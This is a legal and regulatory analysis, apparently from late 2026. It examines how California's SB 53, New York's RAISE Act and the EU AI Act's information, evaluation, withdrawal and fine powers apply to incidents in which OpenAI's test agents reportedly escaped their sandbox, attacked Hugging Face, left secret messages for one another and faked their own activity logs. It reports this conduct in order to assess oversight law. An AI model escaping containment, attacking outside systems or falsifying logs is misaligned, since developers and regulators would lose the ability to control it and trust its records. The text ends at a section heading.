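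The clause on catastrophic risk comes closer to applying. The agents' conduct fits the definition in two ways, because they carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the harm was far too small to qualify. A lawyer could argue that any harm counts once a model behaves in one of the listed ways, since the clause refers simply to "harm". This is a poor reading, because a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage has not materialised until something on that scale happens.

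The remaining category, deception, requires no injury. *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a report by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Mission Local also describes reportable incidents as those that happen outside an evaluation. The statute's exclusion is narrower than both accounts suggest. It appears only in the clause on deception and covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's own controls. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED reports that the models had instructions to hack, but nobody had told them to leave the test environment or attack another company.

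OpenAI could reply that by running a hacking test with the safety filters switched off, a developer invites the model to defeat any security it meets, including the developer's own. This argument is somewhat persuasive for the software flaw that let the agents out. It is less persuasive for hiding things from OpenAI, which the agents were not asked to do. If the exclusion covered every hacking test, a model could deceive its developer in any way during such a test without creating a duty to report.

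According to Mission Local's summary of its findings, the research organisation METR concluded that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a clear example of deceiving a monitor, in this case OpenAI, although breaking through a security flaw is not in itself deception.

The last condition is that the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", and neither statute provides a baseline for measuring the increase. Hundreds of agents joined an attack on a real company and some agents concealed what they were doing, which could reasonably count as an increase. But it would also be reasonable to conclude that agents looking for the answers to a test were nowhere near causing $1 billion of damage. The argument for a duty to report is therefore credible but not certain to succeed.

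California's officials took the opposite view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The evidence of faked logs was not yet public when he spoke, because METR's report did not appear until late August. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is true, but it does not address the clause on deception.

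If the clause did apply, and the deadlines ran from 21 July, when OpenAI acknowledged its role, a report would have been due by 5 August in California and within 72 hours, by 24 July, in New York. The company could have claimed more time in either state if it found the faked logs only later. New York would also need to show a connection with the state, because its act covers only models at least partly developed, deployed or operating there. This could be a serious obstacle for a research model that ran only in data centres elsewhere.

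The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts similar to the Hugging Face case, and that none of these triggered California's law either. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes OpenAI as saying that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing SB 53 from the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also concludes that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

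### Enforcement so far

Because incident reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether California has received any. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack. Mission Local does not give its legal basis, but SB 53 lets the state sue over more than a failure to report. A large developer must also follow its own safety framework or face the same $1 million penalty, and the framework must cover the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. If OpenAI's framework promised precautions against that risk and the company did not take them, the state could sue even if the intrusion was not reportable.

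In February 2026, the Midas Project, a campaign group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law sets a very low floor, essentially requiring a company to choose its own safety plan, follow it and be honest about it. The California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but did not say whether it would act on the complaint.

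Employees may be a better source of such complaints than campaigners. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against a covered employee who reports a violation to the attorney general, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe it occurred. An engineer who thinks the company wrongly classed a deception incident as trivial could therefore report it. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

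New York has nothing to enforce before 2027, but the state has been preparing. Its new office is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), and it made its first full-time hire in September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). In November the state opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement team on 17 November, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

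### What neither state can do

Neither statute lets the state order a model off the market because it is dangerous. Officials also cannot use these laws to order a repair, enter a company's premises, run their own tests or make a developer warn the public. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage their risks while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. For incidents, the statute provides little power to verify. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews a short statement, but the act gives it no power to demand the logs that would confirm it.

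SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further by requiring annual third-party audits and the ability to shut a model down. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

New York's ban on operating without a filed disclosure statement is only a registration rule, and the penalty of $1,000 a day is negligible for a large developer. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state may take enforcement action against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how.

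Rules are New York's more promising tool. The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), the codified section 1429, allows the office to consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It gives an open-ended list of examples: information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing, and the delivery of safety frameworks to the office. The office could probably require a root-cause analysis after each incident, as the EU does, and might go on to require reports of near misses. Developers could then object that the office was rewriting a definition the legislature had deliberately kept narrow. If such a rule survived, it would have some force, because the attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to transmit a document required under the act.

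By contrast, SB 53 authorises California's Office of Emergency Services to adopt regulations only for approving federal reporting schemes, so a wider duty to report would need a new statute.

Even New York's power seems limited to obtaining information. Spangler reports that Governor Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", a means of shutting an AI system down. Section 1429 allows rules that implement the act, but the act does not require developers to build a kill switch, so the governor would probably have to go back to the legislature. She also launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and to help DIGIT review safety frameworks. The Paypers reports that the center is backed by $55 million in donations and capital. The center can test any model that is on sale,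 but the RAISE Act does not require developers to give it access to unreleased models.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, combines requirements similar to California's with independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers. Audits matter for incident reporting because in California and New York, which have no such check, the developer alone decides at first whether an event meets the definition of an incident. An auditor with access to the company's incident records could find incidents that the developer missed or classed too low, but would add little if given only the published framework and a list of the incidents already reported.

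## The EU's power to demand information and test models

The European Commission can demand information from developers under Article 91 of the AI Act and evaluate their models under Article 92. Officials in California and New York learn mostly what developers choose to write in their reports. The Commission has held both powers since 2 August 2026. It sent its first requests for information three weeks later, but by early December there was no public sign that it had evaluated a model.

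### How a request for information works

Article 91 applies to every general-purpose model, including those without systemic risk. The Commission can ask for documentation the act already requires a provider to keep, such as a technical description of the model, and for any further information it needs to judge whether the provider complies with the act. After an incident, the further information is likely to matter more than the standard documentation, which will not contain logs of an agent's actions or staff messages about them. Because requests for further information must relate to compliance, a provider that believes the act does not cover its unreleased models could dispute a request about one.

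The optional structured dialogue before a request can help the AI Office find out which documents exist and ask for the right ones. The request itself, in the European Commission's text of the article, must state:

- its legal basis and purpose;
- the information required;
- the deadline;
- the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The act does not specify how long the deadline should be. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains procedural rules and took effect on 10 August, requires the Commission to take the provider's interests into account when it sets a deadline. The Commission may extend the deadline if the provider gives good reasons before it expires.

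The provider must answer, either itself or through its representative. A company answers through the people with legal authority to act for it. Lawyers may send the reply, but the company remains fully responsible for it, including any omissions.

A request for information also gives the Commission more time to impose a fine. Under the procedural rules, it normally has five years from the conduct in question. Each request restarts that period, as does an invitation to a structured dialogue, but the total cannot exceed ten years.

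The Commission's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can also ask the Commission to request information. The panel must give reasons, and the information must be necessary and proportionate for its tasks, but the Commission may still refuse.

Article 91 does not let officials question employees or enter offices. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. According to a law firm's guide on Mondaq, the powers to interview staff and inspect premises come from Article 75a, which concerns AI systems rather than models. The AI Office supervises a system if the same company made both the system and its underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Since an agent is a system, Article 75a could be useful after an escape, though the same doubt about unreleased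 products applies.

### How an evaluation works

The AI Office may evaluate a model on either of two grounds, after consulting the AI Board, a body of representatives from the member states. It may check whether a provider complies with the act, but only if the provider's answers to its requests for information were insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, and for this it does not have to request information first.

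The European Commission's text of Article 92 mentions access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A customer's software uses an API (application programming interface) to send queries to a model and receive its answers. Evaluators with only API access see little more than a customer does, and the provider's safety filters may hide what the model can do. Source code shows how the company trains or runs the model, but what the model has learned is in its weights, which Article 92 does not mention.

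The procedural rules do mention them. The access that the Commission can request may include:

- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it runs;
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

The provider must also remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. For example, a filter that blocks all questions about weapons would impede evaluators testing whether a model can help to build one. The power covers "further appropriate technical means", a broad phrase for which source code is only an example. A provider's objection that procedural rules cannot add model weights to a power that mentions only source code would therefore look weak.

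The Commission can require a provider to stop logging the Commission's access to a model, to the extent that the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. A company that could read the test questions in its logs would learn which dangers worry the Commission, and could train its next model to pass. But companies also use logs to detect theft, and giving outsiders access to a model's weights gives thieves another way to reach them. In its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, asked for stronger safeguards for "model integrity and security" in the draft rules. The final rules require outside experts to follow security protocols, which the Commission must assess before it appoints the experts.

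The Commission can find these experts through an open call, a standing list or public procurement, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. To judge their independence, it looks at shared ownership, staff and resources, and at any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract counts against an expert but does not automatically disqualify them. This flexibility is probably unavoidable, since many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by testing them for the companies. The provider can raise concerns about an expert's independence or qualifications but cannot veto the appointment.

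The AI Office can also hold a structured dialogue before requesting access, to learn about the provider's internal testing and safeguards.

The Commission may well need both powers to investigate a model's escape from a closed test environment. An evaluation can show whether the model tends to break out, but the Commission would need documents to find out whether the company's staff saw warning signs and ignored them.

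### Alerts from the scientific panel

The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members for renewable two-year terms. Most work in universities, and all serve in a personal capacity. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel may also send one if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, for example when the provider has not declared it. The alert must identify the provider's contact point and set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

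An alert requires a simple majority of the panel's members, or at least 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rules. The threshold protects providers from alerts that only a few experts support, but it could slow the panel down when a danger is urgent. After an alert, the Commission informs the AI Board and may then use any of its powers over general-purpose models, but it is not obliged to act.

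The panel can look for evidence itself before it votes, and its right to prompt a request for information may help if the evidence is inside a company. In practice, the panel will often depend on what companies have already disclosed. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a secondhand account of Euronews' reporting, says the experts were concerned that many incidents may go unreported. The Commission's short notice of the meeting does not mention an alert.

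### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests in late August, but sources disagree on the day. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August and quotes the heading of the request. The guide on Mondaq gives Saturday 29 August. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, wrote about enforcement of the act on LinkedIn that weekend. The requests were therefore probably sent on 24 August and publicised on 29 August.

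Companies received two sets of requests, one on safety and security and one on copyright and training data. The Commission said on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received requests on these two subjects. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen, in an interview on 9 October, put the numbers at about 10 companies for security and about 20 for copyright, so the Commission's figure almost certainly covers both sets. The guide on Mondaq and Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) instead apply the figure to the copyright set alone.

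The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In the October interview, Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe*.

The safety and security requests asked about:

- protection against the theft of a model, whether by people or by other AI systems;
- whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of;
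- the access that providers give to outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations;
- how providers monitor the use of a model after its release.

All but one of these questions come from Nemko Digital's summary of Virkkunen's interview with Euractiv. Constantin takes the other, on closed environments, from Virkkunen's remarks to the scientific panel. The questions concern a company's general precautions, and a provider could answer all of them without describing any incident.

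The Commission sent the requests with guidance on how outside evaluation should work. Virkkunen has said the act requires the use of outside experts for very capable models. That goes a little further than the text, since Article 55 requires providers to evaluate such models but not to have outsiders do it. The Code of Practice contains a clearer commitment to external evaluation.

The copyright requests went to companies that had neither published the summary of training content required by the act nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Each company was asked for its summary and an account of how it complies with EU copyright law.

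Mätzler reports that the requests carried the heading "Simple request for information". The heading is confusing because, in the AI Office's parallel regime for AI systems, a company has no duty to reply to a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. It states that the provider "shall supply the information requested", so a provider that did not reply because of the heading would be taking a serious risk.

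### Questions about the escapes

When OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' intrusions in July, officials had no power to compel an answer. A Commission official told reporters on 31 July that the companies would send more information and that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally", The Indian Express reported.

On 14 October, Euronews described formal requests that followed insufficient voluntary disclosures by the companies. These were probably the August requests rather than a separate round, because when Virkkunen described the sequence to Portuguese journalists on 9 November, she mentioned only the August requests and a second set of questions that the Commission had sent to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. If so, the Euronews report gave the reason for the August requests.

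By November every company had answered the August requests, and the AI Office was still analysing the replies. The new questions were about the incidents themselves. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. It still had to ask this nearly four months after the Hugging Face intrusion. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the reports did not give the Commission a complete picture.

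Part of her explanation was that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also told the journalists the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. A formal request does not help much when a company is unaware of incidents, because it can truthfully answer that it knows of three when its agents caused ten. But a request for the logs could reveal incidents the company had missed, if it kept the logs and the AI Office had enough people to read them.

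Virkkunen said that other companies had also had incidents, but she named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the November questions. This is weak evidence that openness brings more scrutiny, though companies might conclude that it does. The two companies had also had some of the most serious known incidents, and the August security requests went to about 10 companies.

The procedural rules give companies another reason to hesitate over voluntary disclosure. If the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, the accused provider can obtain access to the Commission's evidence file. Anyone who has voluntarily supplied documents for those proceedings is taken to agree to this access. The rules protect business secrets, and usually only the accused company's outside lawyers and experts see unredacted documents. Even so, a developer that helped the Commission investigate a competitor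 might not want the competitor's lawyers to read its documents.

No such proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic were public by early December. Euronews wrote in October that the Commission was investigating the companies, but Virkkunen said in November that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the AI Office briefed an advisory forum on its enforcement work.

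Four months is too short a time to conclude that the Commission will not go further. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission began formal proceedings against X within months of that law's duties taking effect in August 2023, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but he argues that platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions. It is not yet clear whether AI companies have reacted the same way.

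### Signatories and other providers

A provider that signs the Code of Practice is still subject to Articles 91 and 92. According to Christoph's account of the Commission's guidelines, a provider that has not signed can expect to receive more requests for information and give more detailed answers. This is because a signatory can point to measures in the code that the Commission already accepts, while another provider has to explain its own methods and show that they are good enough.

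Christoph suggests that more companies will have a reason to sign if the AI Office makes this difference visible, and names Meta as the obvious test. The first requests do not provide that test, because OpenAI and Anthropic, which both received requests, have signed the code, and nobody has confirmed whether Meta received one. Euractiv asked Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral, but none had replied by the time it published.

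The Commission's choice of which companies to send requests to in August seems to have depended on whether they were already talking to the AI Office. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not asked every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some of them in recent months. The copyright requests also left out companies that had joined informal talks. A company can therefore receive fewer formal requests by cooperating early, even if it has not signed the code. But if an incident is serious enough, neither signing the code nor warning Brussels early will spare a company a formal request, as OpenAI and Anthropic found.

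### Staff

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Three days after that report, AP wrote that the EU was adding 38 people to the AI Office to monitor AI companies. The two figures may overlap. If they don't, the total would be 74, less than half of the 160 that Pour Demain recommends for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

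The August requests alone produced about 10 sets of answers on security and 20 on copyright, some presumably long and technical. The office also has to read incident reports, follow new models and prepare any evaluations. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act, part of the Digital Omnibus package, added to its work by making it supervise many AI systems as well as models. Christoph notes that the Commission's Digital Services Act team started with more staff and years of experience in competition cases.

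Headcount is an imperfect measure, since a few people who know how to elicit dangerous behaviour from a model may be more useful than a larger team without that skill. Virkkunen said in October that the models had become so advanced that evaluating them was increasingly difficult and required talent, expertise and enough time. Outside experts can supply some of the skill, but the office still needs staff who can choose the right tests and judge the results.

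The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise. The Commission is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this work. These environments would make the office less dependent on the companies' infrastructure, but they would have to contain models that have already broken out of their developers' test environments.

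## The EU's power to order mitigation, restriction or withdrawal

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission tell a provider to comply with the act, to reduce a risk its model poses, or to limit or end the model's availability in the EU. A Commission spokesman raised this power publicly in September 2026, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents.

### Three measures and their conditions

The current wording of the article is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the act that includes the July 2026 amendments. The Commission may request a measure only "where necessary and appropriate", and the other conditions vary by measure.

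| What the Commission may request | Further condition |
|---|---|
| Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None |
| Mitigation measures | An evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level" |
| Restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it | None |

Articles 53 and 54 set out providers' basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation, having a copyright policy and, for companies outside the EU, appointing an EU representative. Article 93's list omits Article 55, which sets the extra duties for models with systemic risk. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, summarises these as evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and ensuring cybersecurity. If a provider fails to report a serious incident, the Commission can fine it, but no measure in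 Article 93 is designed to make it report. This gap probably matters little, because the Commission can demand the same facts under Article 91.

Mitigation means making a model less dangerous, for example by adding a filter that refuses requests to break into computers. The Commission must evaluate the model itself before ordering mitigation, so even an alarming incident report or another body's tests are not enough. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Bad results could lead the AI Office to start its own evaluation, but could not replace it.

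The article sets the lightest conditions on its harshest measures. The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model without evaluating it, and the text does not require that the provider has broken the law or that the model carries systemic risk. Read literally, the article lets the Commission take a model off the market without the evaluation it would need before asking for a filter. A court would probably limit this power by asking whether the measure was necessary. If a filter would have removed the danger, the provider could argue that withdrawal went too far. The Commission could reply that it had no time for an evaluation, or avoid the argument by suspending access only until the provider installs the filter.

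The act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, though the definitions presumably carry over to models. Withdrawal means keeping a system from reaching the market, and recall means getting it back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. The act does not define restriction, which could be as narrow as turning off one feature or limiting access to vetted customers. These measures concern the EU market, so a provider could keep the model online elsewhere. They are also poorly suited to a model that a company uses only internally, even if the act covers such models.

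### Why a "request" is binding

Article 93 does not expressly require the provider to comply with a request, so the request has the force of an order only because the provider can be fined under Article 101. The word "request" may have been chosen because the procedure is meant to start with talks.

The Commission cannot itself carry out the measures it orders. Only the provider, or a company that hosts the model for it, can switch the model off, and if the provider refuses, the Commission's remedy is a fine. The act is stricter about AI systems, because since the 2026 amendments the AI Office can charge a company that disobeys an order about a system up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day.

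Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its sentence on how to set the amount, but it gives the Commission only the power to fine. A provider that earns more from a model than it expects to lose in a fine could therefore keep the model online for some time. The act does not make clear how soon the Commission could fine the provider again for the same refusal.

### Dialogue and binding commitments

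Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers during these talks to mitigate that risk, Article 93(3) lets the Commission make the offer binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, under which a company can promise to change its behaviour and so end an investigation without a finding that it broke the law.

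Providers have reason to prefer this route because they help design the remedy and avoid an order. The Commission does too, because Article 93(3) lets it obtain mitigation without an evaluation. After an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion, a company could promise stronger barriers around its test environments within weeks, whereas an evaluation would first have to show that the model posed a systemic risk. But it is hard to write commitments that somebody can check. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, other providers will conclude that the AI Office does not want a confrontation.

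The consequences of breaking a commitment are less clear. For AI systems, the amended act makes a broken commitment punishable in its own right, but Article 101 does not list commitments among its grounds for a fine. The Commission could argue that a commitment it has made binding counts as a measure requested under Article 93, but the provider offered the commitment and the Commission did not request it. It would be safer for the Commission to request the same measure formally and fine the provider if it refuses. The Commission's procedural rules of July 2026 also let it reopen closed proceedings if a provider breaks its commitments, the measures do not work, or the risk changes significantly.

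The AI Office intends to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if those are not sufficient, according to the European Commission's published answers to common questions.

### The size of a fine

Article 101 sets a single maximum, 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

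- breaks a relevant provision of the act;
- fails to supply documents or information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93;
- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for providers with a turnover below €500 million.

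Christoph mistakenly gives the maximum fine for withholding information or access as 1 per cent of turnover, which would be €100 million for the same provider. The figure probably comes from Article 99(5), which sets a maximum of 1 per cent or €7.5 million for misleading answers to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI products. The 2026 amendments extended that lower maximum to misleading answers given to the AI Office about AI systems, so the confusion will probably persist. Under the amended act, OpenAI would risk a fine of up to 1 per cent of its turnover for a misleading answer about ChatGPT, which is a system, and up to 3 per cent for one about the model behind it.

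Article 101 gives small companies no special treatment, whereas Article 99 caps their fines at the lower of the two figures. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory owe €15 million for a breach concerning its model, but the Commission must keep every fine proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. It must also consider commitments the provider has made under Article 93(3) or in a code of practice, so signing a code may reduce a later fine.

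### Hearings and court review

Article 94 gives providers the rights that companies have when a national authority acts against an unsafe product. These rights come from Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the EU's general law on product checks. The authority must state the exact grounds for its measure, communicate the measure without delay, and tell the company what remedies are available and their deadlines. It must give the company at least 10 working days to respond before it takes the measure.

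A fine requires a separate hearing. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of no more than 50 pages. The draft rules allowed 14 days. CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases, and for the option of a longer reply. The Commission gave providers more time but allowed no exceptions to the page limit.

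The EU's Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction over fines under Article 101 and can cancel, reduce or increase them. The act has no equivalent clause for measures under Article 93, but a provider can bring an ordinary action for annulment under the EU treaties. The judges can then strike down an unlawful measure but cannot replace it with a milder one. The Commission would have a weak case for arguing that a "request" is not open to challenge, because the EU courts look at a measure's legal effects rather than its name, and a provider that ignores an Article 93 request risks a fine.

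Challenging the measure in court does not suspend it. The provider must apply separately for a suspension and show that waiting for the judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm. Proportionality would probably be central to the main case, since EU law requires the Commission to choose the least burdensome measure that achieves its aim.

### Urgent action before a hearing

In urgent cases, the Commission can take measures under Article 93, such as requesting a model's withdrawal, before it hears the provider. Article 94 applies Article 18 of the product law to models, and Article 18 waives the advance hearing when a measure is too urgent to wait for one, for example because of a danger to health or safety. The Commission must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

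The procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures against a provider before opening proceedings for a fine, a power that the act itself does not contain. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, which means evidence that looks sufficient before the provider has answered it. The measures can include keeping a model off the market, and the rules do not limit how long they may last.

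CCIA Europe asked the Commission to delete this provision from the draft. It argued that EU law grants interim powers only over AI systems, and that procedural rules cannot extend the act they implement. If the provision stayed, CCIA Europe wanted it to include a right to be heard and to require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The Commission kept the provision and added neither condition.

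The association has a point about the legal basis, because the act authorises the Commission to write rules on evaluations and on proceedings for fines, but not on orders to take a model off the market. The Commission could answer that the rules only spell out existing powers, since Article 93 already allows it to withdraw a model and Article 18 already allows it to do so urgently. That answer works for withdrawals, but the interim order would still be hard to enforce. Article 101 provides penalties for failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93 and does not mention interim measures under the procedural rules. In an emergency, the Commission would therefore have a stronger legal basis if it relied on Article 93. The missing right to be heard is a smaller problem, because Article 94 applies whether or not the procedural rules repeat it.

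### From a dangerous capability to an order

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a model sold in the EU can find and exploit flaws in hospital software without human help. The case could proceed as follows.

1. The AI Office consults the AI Board and starts an evaluation. The board can only advise. The Commission decides what access to the model the evaluators need and orders the provider to grant it.
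2. The evaluators confirm the capability. The Commission decides whether their findings amount to a serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at EU level.
3. The AI Office may invite the provider to a structured dialogue. The provider decides whether to offer commitments, such as blocking this kind of work for customers whose identity it has not checked. The Commission decides whether to accept them and make them binding.
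4. If the offer is inadequate, the Commission informs the provider of the mitigation it has in mind and the reasons for it. The provider has at least 10 working days to respond, after which the Commission decides whether to request the measure.
5. If users still get round the new safeguards, the Commission can propose a restriction, for example that the provider supply the model only to vetted security firms. The provider again has at least 10 working days to respond.
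6. The provider carries out the order, challenges it in court, or does both.
7. If the provider refuses, the Commission opens proceedings, sends its preliminary findings, waits at least 21 days for a reply and decides on a fine. The Court of Justice can change the amount.

The two hearings before a restriction take at least 20 working days. The evaluation adds to that time and has no legal deadline. The Commission could save time by proposing a restriction immediately after the evaluation, or by relying on urgency and hearing the provider later, but it would then have to explain to a court why it did not try a milder measure.

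The Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, but national authorities may ask it to act, and companies that build products on a model may complain about its provider. Because the act treats the AI Office as part of the Commission, the Commission can choose which enforcement decisions need approval from its political leadership.

### Hosted models and published weights

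These powers work only if the provider can do what the Commission asks. A company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access through a website or an API usually can. It can refuse connections and accounts from the EU within hours, add a filter for all users, or turn off a single feature. Some Europeans would disguise their location to get around a block, but most businesses would not try. A block would also stop every product that relies on the model from working until its maker found a substitute. CCIA Europe warns that measures against one model could affect many applications built on it.

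Other companies publish a model's weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. If the Commission ordered the withdrawal of such a model, the provider could delete the files from its own pages and ask hosting platforms to do the same, which would reduce new downloads. But the provider can't delete or disable the copies that people already have and can pass on. A recall, as the act defines it for AI systems, is therefore impossible. Mitigation also fails, because users can keep the old version or remove a safeguard from the new one.

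CCIA Europe makes the same objection more cautiously, writing that interim measures "could be technically unworkable, especially for open-source models". The objection is sound for copies already in circulation, but it does not excuse the provider from removing its own files. A fine for failing to do more than that would be hard to justify, since Article 101 requires intent or negligence and a provider is not negligent for failing to do something impossible. Article 93 applies only to providers, so the Commission cannot use it against a hosting platform or a user who merely keeps a copy. National authorities can act against a product built on the weights if it breaks the act's rules for AI systems, but they would have to do so product by product.

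A company that gives its model weights to a few cloud firms under contract falls between these two cases. It knows which firms have copies and can require them to disable those copies.

An order covering a model with open weights is fully effective only if it comes before the weights are published. After that, it can at best slow the model's spread. The Commission seems able to use its interim power to keep such a model off the market, provided it has evidence of an infringement and knows that a release is coming. It might have some warning, since Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for systemic risk or of learning that it will.

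### Older models and the 2026 amendments

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the act. Until then, the Commission cannot enforce duties that are not yet due, and it would struggle to show the infringement that an interim measure requires. Article 93 allows withdrawal without an infringement, so the Commission could argue that it can already order the withdrawal of an older model that proves dangerous. The provider would answer that lawmakers allowed the extra time so that such models could stay on the market. The wording supports the Commission's argument, but the Commission has not tested it. The dispute matters less for older models with published weights, because people have had years to copy them.

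The Digital Omnibus, which amended the act in July 2026, did not change the powers in Articles 93 and 101. Wilson Sonsini notes that it postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems but not the start of the Commission's powers over models. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office another way to stop a dangerous product. For the systems it supervises, such as ChatGPT, the office can order changes, accept binding commitments and impose daily penalties. It can also withdraw or recall a system, but must first notify the national authority responsible for that market.

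The office could therefore block a chatbot or an agent without restricting the underlying model. To do so, it would need to show a breach of the rules for systems, and the main requirements for high-risk uses do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, Article 93 is the more useful power against a dangerous general-purpose model.

### The warning of September 2026

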